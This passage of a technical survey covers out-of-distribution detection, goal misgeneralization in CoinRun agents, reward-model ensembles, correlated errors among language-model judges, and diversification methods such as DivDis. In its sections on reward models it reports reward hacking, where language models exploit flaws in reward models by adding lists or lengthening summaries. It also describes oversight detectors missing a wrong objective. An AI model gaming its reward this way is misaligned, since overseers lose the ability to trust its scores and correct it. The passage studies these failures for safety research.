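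Confidence scores can be low for familiar inputs and high for new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and no label gets a high probability. The scores barely separated these familiar photographs from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it classified actual trucks. Across 14 networks and three sets of new pictures, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of the new ones.

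Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies. One is an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task whose outputs researchers compare or combine. Disagreement among the models estimates *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about which function is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while new kinds of input remain as possible as before. When they applied a related Bayesian method to the last layer of a network, detection did get worse with more training data. That layer was small and linear, so enough data can determine its parameters. In a larger network, underspecification could let disagreement persist, but only if training produced models that really differed, which it often doesn't.

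Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds unrelated pictures to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. This improved detection of most kinds of new objects. But the network became over 10% less accurate on familiar objects photographed under different conditions, because it had learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar-looking pictures in general. Adding a "something else" class has a similar limit. In one test, the network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then classified bottles and cans as something else, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

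Larger models are better at distinguishing new classes from familiar ones. With maximum softmax probability, a standard network accepted 77% of the pictures in a hard set of new classes, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. A very large network pretrained on internet-scale data accepted 56%, and the best of four confidence scores reduced this to 45%. Even for this network, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation.

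Generative models have a different problem, which Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds that *x* is new = prior odds × *p*(*x* | new) / *p*(*x* | familiar)

A generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between new and familiar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and new inputs from one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is much more likely to be new. Ranking numbers by that likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86, whereas treating larger numbers as more likely to be new gives 0.92. Choosing the second ranking requires knowing that new numbers tend to be large. The background model of Ren and colleagues can be read as a guess at the missing numerator, and how well it works depends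 on how closely new inputs resemble corrupted familiar ones.

This criticism has not ended the practice. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction for practitioners, still calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) discusses the criticism and adds that an AUROC reflects both the quality of a measure and the kind of shift in the test, so a good result on one benchmark is little evidence of how the measure will perform on other shifts. The scores do often work, and the examples suggest that a classifier's features reveal a new kind of object if it differs from the old ones in some respect that the classifier needed for its task. If the old objects are cats and trucks, house numbers differ from them in this way, but dogs don't.

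### When a detector can be guaranteed to work

Experiments can only show how particular detectors do on particular data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any method could work in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their setting, a learner trains only on familiar examples and is then tested on a mix of familiar and new ones. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible for its type of detector. The same method must do this for every case within a stated range of possible familiar and new data.

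If the range of possible new data is unrestricted, no method of detecting it succeeds. Familiar and new inputs may then overlap, and the best way to classify inputs in the overlap depends on new data the learner has never seen. Fang and colleagues prove that detection often remains impossible even if the two sources never produce the same input. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet that condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a detector that works everywhere.

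Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed detectors of any form and let the required number of examples vary from case to case, and found that separate sources are still not enough. Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1. Familiar inputs fill the whole interval apart from one narrow gap, and all new inputs fall inside the gap. However many examples the learner collects, they will leave empty stretches between them, and it can't tell which stretch contains the gap. It may miss every new input if it accepts inputs from the empty stretches, but rejecting them means rejecting nearly all the familiar inputs that come later. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when half of all inputs are new, no method can guarantee an expected error below a quarter.

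The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the complexity of the detectors is limited and one of the permitted detectors is perfect.

Detection becomes possible under the stronger assumption that every new input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. No new input does, and as examples accumulate, the balls cover almost all the familiar inputs. A known limit on the size of the region that familiar inputs occupy also makes it possible to calculate in advance how many examples the learner needs.

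Smooth densities are an alternative to a fixed distance. A density *g* describes how thickly inputs are spread, and it is smooth in the required sense, called Hölder continuity, if for known constants *C* and γ

|*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)| ≤ *C* |*a* − *b*|^γ

for all inputs *a* and *b*. If the density of new inputs satisfies this and the sources are separate, it is zero at every familiar example and can only rise slowly from there. Few new inputs can then lie close to a familiar one, so small balls around the examples are nearly safe. In the example with the gap, new inputs would have to be packed into a very narrow space, which the condition forbids. It is also sufficient if the familiar density is smooth. The learner then estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is clearly above zero.

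Knowing τ means knowing how small the smallest important difference will be, which depends on how the system describes its inputs. In CoinRun, moving the coin from the end of a level changes only a few pixels, while two ordinary training levels differ in their whole layout. If the system compares pixels, τ would therefore have to be tiny. If its description lists the coin's position, the original level and the one with the moved coin are far apart. For the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to their network, no positive τ would have worked, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. The assumption therefore still requires knowledge of the domain, which somebody must have put into the description.

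A small τ can also require many examples. Dividing each of *d* dimensions into ten parts produces 10^*d* cells, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. If familiar pictures were spread over much of that space, covering it with small balls would take more examples than anyone could collect. Real pictures occupy a far smaller part of the space, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that part.

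Assuming that the new data is smooth means assuming that novel cases are spread broadly. An attacker who alters pictures as little as possible violates this assumption, and so might a faulty camera that adds the same faint mark to every picture. The learner also needs the values of *C* and γ before it receives any new data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because their benchmarks have convenient properties like these. A situation nobody foresaw may not have them.

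### New in a way that matters

Even a perfect detector of new sources would not be enough to determine when a system should doubt its objective, because almost every situation outside training is new in some respect and most of the differences are irrelevant. Armstrong proposed a research programme in 2026 on extending human values to new situations, and its first stage addresses this problem. He wants an AI to recognise when a situation is new in a way that could affect the values it was trained to serve, and to stop when that happens. He contrasts this with being out of distribution in general, which "happens all the time".

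*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) compares ordinary confidence scores with a detector that raises an alarm only if the robot performs its task worse. In one test, a change in the environment made the task easier. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the new datasets and a similar confidence score flagged 98.6%, while the task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. But this detector needs a reliable measure of performance. If a robot's objective is wrong, its measure of performance may be wrong in the same way. For example, an agent that values running to the right would register no drop in performance when the coin moves.

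Li and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why the data can't supply the missing standard. A training set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs divided among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A generative model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. That is right if the user cares about breeds, but the model should ignore breeds if the user wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. Li and colleagues conclude that the user has to define what counts as out of distribution, and that the definition may be hard to write down.

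Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested detectors directly on a wrong objective. They trained a CoinRun agent on the original kind of level and tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent could ask an expert for help whenever its score crossed a threshold. The expert, a second agent trained with the coin in varying places, then chose the next move. If the scores detected the relevant change, the agent would ask for help when it came to the misplaced coin.

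When the agent used its uncertainty about its next move to decide when to ask for help, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. They applied it to both the raw images and the agent's internal features. All these methods did better than never asking, but none did better than asking equally often at random moments, and random asking clearly beat the uncertainty scores. Random asking probably did well because some requests came early in a level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

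To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels themselves, which no deployed system could do. Both learned when to hand control to the expert and did far better than the other methods. The one given the raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the original agent's internal features asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without (13.4%). It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic.

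The pixels therefore showed that the situation had changed, but nothing in the agent's training had made those pixels more important than the background pattern. This is worse than the case of the dogs, because a shortcut lets an agent ignore whatever distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective. Its own features are then least informative about the change that should make it doubt its objective. An independent detector trained on raw images avoids that problem, but it has to pick out a few relevant pixels from all the others.

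### How rare cases affect alarms

Important changes are also rare, and this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 differs from training in a way that matters to the objective. A detector catches 95% of these and raises false alarms in 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 situations:

- 100 matter, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 do not matter, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

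Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are correct. If the system stopped to ask a person at each alarm, that person would answer about 53 unnecessary questions for every useful one. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The AUROC hides this problem because it compares one familiar input with one new input, however rare new inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. When they used confidence to detect a digit classifier's mistakes on ordinary test digits, the AUROC was 97%. Mistakes made up only 1.7% of the answers, and the area under the precision–recall curve was 48%.

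Even if only 1.9% of alarms are correct, the system should stop at every one when missing a case does more than about 53 times as much harm as stopping. But an assistant that interrupts its user in one situation out of twenty, almost always unnecessarily, may not be worth using. A detector that recognised relevant changes would raise fewer false alarms, though it would need some account of which changes are relevant.

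### An objective that is wrong on familiar inputs

All these methods treat the training data as the standard of what is normal, so they can't reveal an objective that was already wrong in that data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat errors on familiar inputs as a separate problem from detecting new ones, and show that a classifier's confidence helps with both. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, but it usually gave correct answers a higher one. Using confidence to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 93%.

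That success depends on the labels being right. A classifier tends to be less confident about an unusual truck because the other trucks in its training data were labeled correctly. If the labels reward the wrong thing, a system can learn the wrong objective thoroughly and pursue it with high confidence. For example, some systems trained on human feedback became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. When such a system later writes a convincing wrong answer to an ordinary question, both the question and the answer resemble ones from training, where people rewarded similar answers. Some researchers look for anomalies in a network's internal activity instead, but this also requires a set of trusted cases for comparison. If the flaw runs through all the training data, even a better detector would find no shift.

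## Disagreement among models trained the same way

A system can compare several models with one another instead of comparing new data with old. Models trained on the same data may still differ, and an ordinary ensemble uses those differences as an error signal. Engineers train *K* models for one task and vary only something that should not matter, usually the random seed and sometimes also the random sample of data each model gets. They then give every model the same new input, use the average of the outputs as the answer, and use the spread around it as a measure of uncertainty.

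The method exploits underspecification. If different seeds lead to different functions, the models will disagree on inputs where the training data doesn't determine the answer. Armstrong's AI could discover this way that its training mazes didn't determine whether the goal was doors or red things. It could do this without a concept of a door, but it would need several copies of itself that had learned different goals, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that the copies differ.

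### What the spread measures

Suppose each model's output is the true value plus an error *e*. The errors have mean zero and variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The errors are uncorrelated when ρ is 0 and identical when ρ is 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this set-up to compare an ensemble's error with its disagreement.

Averaging *K* outputs averages their errors. The variance of that average has *K* terms for the single models and *K*(*K* − 1) terms for the pairs:

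(1/*K*²) [*K*σ² + *K*(*K* − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)

For the spread, take two models *i* and *j*. Subtracting one output from the other removes the true value and leaves *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, which has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). The sample variance of the *K* outputs is half the average squared difference between pairs, so the expected spread is

σ²(1 − ρ)

With five models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the error variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, but the expected spread is only 0.2. (Afrin and Shihab divide by *K* instead of *K* − 1 to calculate the spread, which gives 0.16.) Someone who thought the models were independent would take 0.2 as the error variance of one model and divide it by five to get 0.04 for the average. The actual error variance is 21 times as large.

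| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the ensemble gets worse and its members disagree less. Adding models hardly helps, because the error variance can't fall below ρσ², which is 0.8 in the example. *K* models reduce error variance only as much as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent ones would, which is about 1.2 for five models in the example. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but their random noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel looks much more certain than it should.

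The spread is still useful if ρ is about the same for all inputs. A larger σ² then increases both the error and the spread, so the inputs with the most disagreement are the riskiest. But ρ may vary between inputs, and Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't be determined from the outputs. If five reward models all give a long answer two extra points, either the answer is better by two points or all five overrate length by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

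CoinRun agents could fail in the same way. If five agents trained on the original levels all learned to run right, they would all run past a misplaced coin and show no disagreement. Simplicity bias makes such agreement likely, because a new random seed changes where training starts but not which features are easy to learn.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter especially in reward models, because training a language model against a reward model amounts to searching for answers that score highly. The search can find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. People tend to rate the answers higher at first and then lower, while the reward model's scores keep rising.

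Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for this in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It chose the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five smaller reward models on those choices, changing only the seed. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong, because human raters disagree about that often. They combined the five scores in three ways:

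- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

A single model that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the average score. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, prevents this if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

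In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The gold model scored these picks up to about 30% higher than answers picked by single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score never declined as the number of answers grew under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers worse.

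The wrong labels in this study were random. Real people may make mistakes that consistently favor one direction, and that bias would affect all five models. Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human judgments and were less optimistic. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on general text, which engineers then fine-tune on human choices. The researchers varied the pretraining as well, training five models from scratch with different seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

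The 25 models were almost equally accurate at predicting held-out human choices. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, and they also gave too high a score to each other's top summaries. A larger reward model scored the summary selected by a single reward model above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and to 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

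Even the more varied ensembles did not end reward hacking. About 8% of the answers that people compared for the assistant task contained lists, and people preferred these answers no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers contained lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and news summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The members of each ensemble had all learned to associate these features with quality, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

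Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between models change whether an answer is rated good. Reinforcement learning can push answers far from that boundary, to where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their evaluation had a similar problem, because the larger reward model that judged the answers had learned from the same human choices. They found more reward hacking when they replaced it with a language model that had not learned from those choices.

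Afrin and Shihab show how searching makes shared errors more harmful. If errors follow a bell curve and the system picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the score overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2*v* log *n*) on average, where *v* is the error variance of the ensemble's average. For the best of 32 answers, the limit is about 1.2 if the five models in the worked example are independent, and 2.4 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, even though the correlated models disagree less.

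### What later studies add

The spread is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five models the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. If the expected spread is 0.2, the estimate would typically fall between about 0.06 and 0.34. They also show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are special cases of a single formula. The average treats uncertainty as irrelevant, the worst-case rule assumes the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and the variance penalty is correct if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. All of these depend on a spread that reflects the real uncertainty.

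*RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and found that none was best throughout. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method, and larger models gained less than expected because they were more often confident when wrong. The paper also describes a source of false disagreement that researchers often overlook. Human choices between two answers to a prompt determine only the difference between their scores, so a reward model can add any constant to both. Two models with different constants will appear to disagree even if they rank every answer the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training the scores to centre on zero.

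Unlike *RewardUQ*, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tested its method in reinforcement learning, using small grid worlds. It reduced reward hacking by 93.6% by giving less weight to a reward when the ensemble or the human raters disagreed about it. This large effect does not contradict the results on lists and long summaries, because discounting can only act on errors that cause disagreement.

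*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the compute-heavy ensemble with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. The standard guarantee for these intervals holds for new data that resembles the held-out data. As a language model is trained, its answers gradually become unlike that data, so distribution shift is a problem again.

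Afrin and Shihab measured how independent existing reward models are of one another when combined in ensembles. Four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on school mathematics, an ensemble of five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. With the plain average, the ensemble picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems. For about another 27%, it picked a wrong answer even though at least one of the 32 candidates was correct.

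### Models from different makers

Combining models from different companies may not solve the problem, because even models with different training data and designs often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random errors.

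Having the same maker explained little of this agreement. In the smaller set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. The rate rose by about 5.5 points when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. Some agreement is expected because certain wrong answers are tempting, but an ensemble should detect those errors. Some may also come from mistakes in the answer key.

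Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each chooses according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The average κ rose with accuracy, and harder questions did not explain the rise. They also found that language models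 used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

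In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 questions, the majority was right about 63% of the time. These figures imply that unanimity raised the odds of a right answer from 2.6 to 1 across all questions to 10 to 1. If the models had made their errors independently, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time, or odds of about 10,000 to 1.

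Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a kind of ensemble that requires training only one model. As with other ensembles, the answers can agree and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 for each case. In one set of science results, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

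The models in a large and varied group do not always all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set, but that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. It also explains that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail at once, so researchers have to measure the rate of shared failure directly.

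Disagreement is therefore better evidence than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, and if both fit the training data equally well, the data did not determine the answer. If they agree, they may both be right or they may share a mistake, and the better the models are, the harder it is to rule out a shared mistake. All these measurements also come from questions with known answers, while an objective has no known answer to check against. Models that learned from the same human judgments will share the errors in those judgments.

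### What would make agreement stronger evidence

Agreement is worth more if the models are unlikely to agree when they are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, that probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

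If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both accept 5%. Choosing a different kind of model helps only if it isn't also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly.

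They also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check requires a little understanding, because somebody has to know that the two claims can't both be true. It can't catch a consistent mistake, such as accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller". An agent that always prefers running right to getting the coin is also consistent, so the check would miss its mistake.

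A system needs evidence from outside the ensemble to detect consistent shared errors, and one additional judge isn't enough. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the ensemble's scores are compared with those of a single imperfect judge, the judge's noise can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. With two outside judges whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, the noise cancels and the shared error can be estimated. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining very different sources, such as an exact checker of answers and a separately trained model. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) shows how to estimate the shared error without a clean outside judge, but the method assumes that a single common factor causes all of that error, and this assumption can't be tested from the data.

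Guaranteeing a limit on an ensemble's errors can also take a lot of outside evidence. When Afrin and Shihab tried this with a real ensemble, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit. They estimate that they would have needed about 100,000.

Outside evidence shows that the models share an error, but if every model has learned the wrong objective, the ensemble doesn't contain the right one. Training five more CoinRun agents with new seeds might produce five more that run to the right. To produce one that pursues the coin, the training method would have to reward the agents for differing from each other.

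## Training models to disagree, then choosing between them

A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background can both fit labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. Unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will be used may include cows on sand, and the two classifiers will disagree about those. *Diversification* trains several models to fit the same labels but disagree on unlabelled data, so that each learns a different interpretation of the task. Lee and colleagues combined it with a way of choosing between the interpretations, and called the result DivDis, for *Diversify and Disambiguate*.

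### How DivDis finds rival readings

DivDis trains one neural network that ends in several *heads*. The shared body of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and each head is a small final layer that turns those features into an answer. Training uses labelled source data (cows on grass and camels on sand) and unlabelled target data from the new situation. It minimises a sum of three terms:

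Σᵢ *L*_fit(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ *L*_MI(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *L*_reg(*f*ᵢ)

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

*L*_fit penalises a head for giving the correct source label a low probability, which keeps every head in the ε-optimal set. *L*_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data:

*L*_MI(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

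The sum runs over all pairs of answers. *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often head *i* answers *a* while head *j* answers *b*, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each head gives its answer overall. The sum is zero if one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Their answers are therefore independent (¼ = ½ × ½), and their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both classify by animal always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common answers. The penalty is therefore lower for the first pair.

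Rewarding the heads for contradicting each other could produce a classifier's "adversary", Lee and colleagues' term for a second classifier that gives the opposite answer on every target picture. The two rely on exactly the same features, so the adversary is not a new reading of the task. It would also call a cow on grass a camel, although the source labels leave no doubt about such pictures. Penalizing mutual information rules out adversaries because each answer determines the other, so the mutual information is again 1 bit.

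The third term, *L*_reg, discourages heads from becoming independent by giving the same answer every time. A head that answers "cow" for every target picture has no mutual information with any other head on those pictures, and it can still fit the source labels if it learns to tell source pictures from target ones. *L*_reg penalises a head when the frequencies of its answers on the target data differ greatly from those the designers expect, which are usually the frequencies in the source labels.

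Lee and colleagues first tried this on points in a square. The labelled points filled only two diagonally opposite quarters, so a vertical line and a horizontal line separated the classes equally well. Two heads started with nearly the same boundary, but after about 100 training steps they moved apart, and each ended up relying on a different coordinate. In a version with three coordinates, independently trained models that differed only in their random seeds all used roughly the same mix of the three, while the DivDis heads specialised.

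### Seeking contradiction instead

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, D-BAT, does reward contradiction. It trains separate models one after another. The first learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second also has to fit the labels, but pays a penalty on each unlabelled input for agreeing with the first:

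*A*(*x*) = −log( *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) )

Here *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the probability of disagreement is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives "cow" a probability of 0.1, the probability of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

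D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. The right answers on the unlabelled data are unknown, but if some function is right on both the labelled and the unlabelled data, the first model's error on the unlabelled data can't exceed its disagreement there with the function that fits the labels but differs from it most. D-BAT searches for that function. In a simplified setting where colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first model uses only colour, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data that contain colours and shapes in new combinations.

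In one D-BAT experiment, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour in training. An ordinary network then got 12.3% of randomly coloured digits right, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. The gain was smaller on pictures of a digit above a car or truck, like those Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had used to study simplicity bias. Accuracy at identifying the vehicle rose from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures came from the test data, but only to 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. On photographs and drawings of household and office items, a single D-BAT model did about as well as an ordinary one.

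Pagliardini and colleagues also describe a way the method can fail. If the unlabelled data look obviously different from the training data, the second model can learn to recognise which set a picture belongs to. It can then agree with the first model on the training data and disagree on the unlabelled data, without learning anything new about animals or digits.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

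After diversification, the heads fit the source data equally well, and one of them has to be selected. Lee and colleagues add up the distances between the heads' predictions for each target picture:

Σ |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)|

A person labels the few pictures with the highest totals, and the method, called *active querying*, keeps the head that gets the most of them right. A cow on sand ranks near the top, and its label shows which head has learned to recognise the animal rather than the background. Labelling a cow on grass, which ranks near the bottom, wouldn't help choose between the heads. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, a single label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, and worked about as well as 32 labels on randomly chosen pictures.

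A more common form of active querying selects the inputs on which a single model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the model has learned a shortcut. A model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them confidently misclassifies a landbird in front of a lake, so this method would not select that picture. Rival heads can reveal the problem by disagreeing about the picture, even when both are confident.

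Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on *Waterbirds*, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They removed every training picture in which the bird and the background didn't match, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better of two ordinary models raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify by the bird. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels.

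With 4 target labels, DivDis also outperformed two fine-tuning methods that had 128, both on the birds and on a similar task with celebrity faces. One method trained a network on the source data plus the labelled target examples, and the other used those examples to retrain only the network's last layer. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, which also learned from the whole unlabelled target set.

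The chest X-rays in which a drain reveals a collapsed lung were a more realistic test, and the gain was modest. The AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for untreated patients and stayed at about 0.90 for patients with a drain. The researchers sampled equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain for the unlabelled data. DivDis received no information about drains, but someone had to know which X-rays showed one to assemble that set.

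A person can sometimes choose between the heads without labelling any examples from the new situation. Software can colour the parts of a picture that most influenced a head's answer. For a training picture of a digit above a vehicle, it coloured the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Both heads gave the same correct answer, but anybody who knew the task was about vehicles could see which head to keep.

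### One human choice in CoinRun

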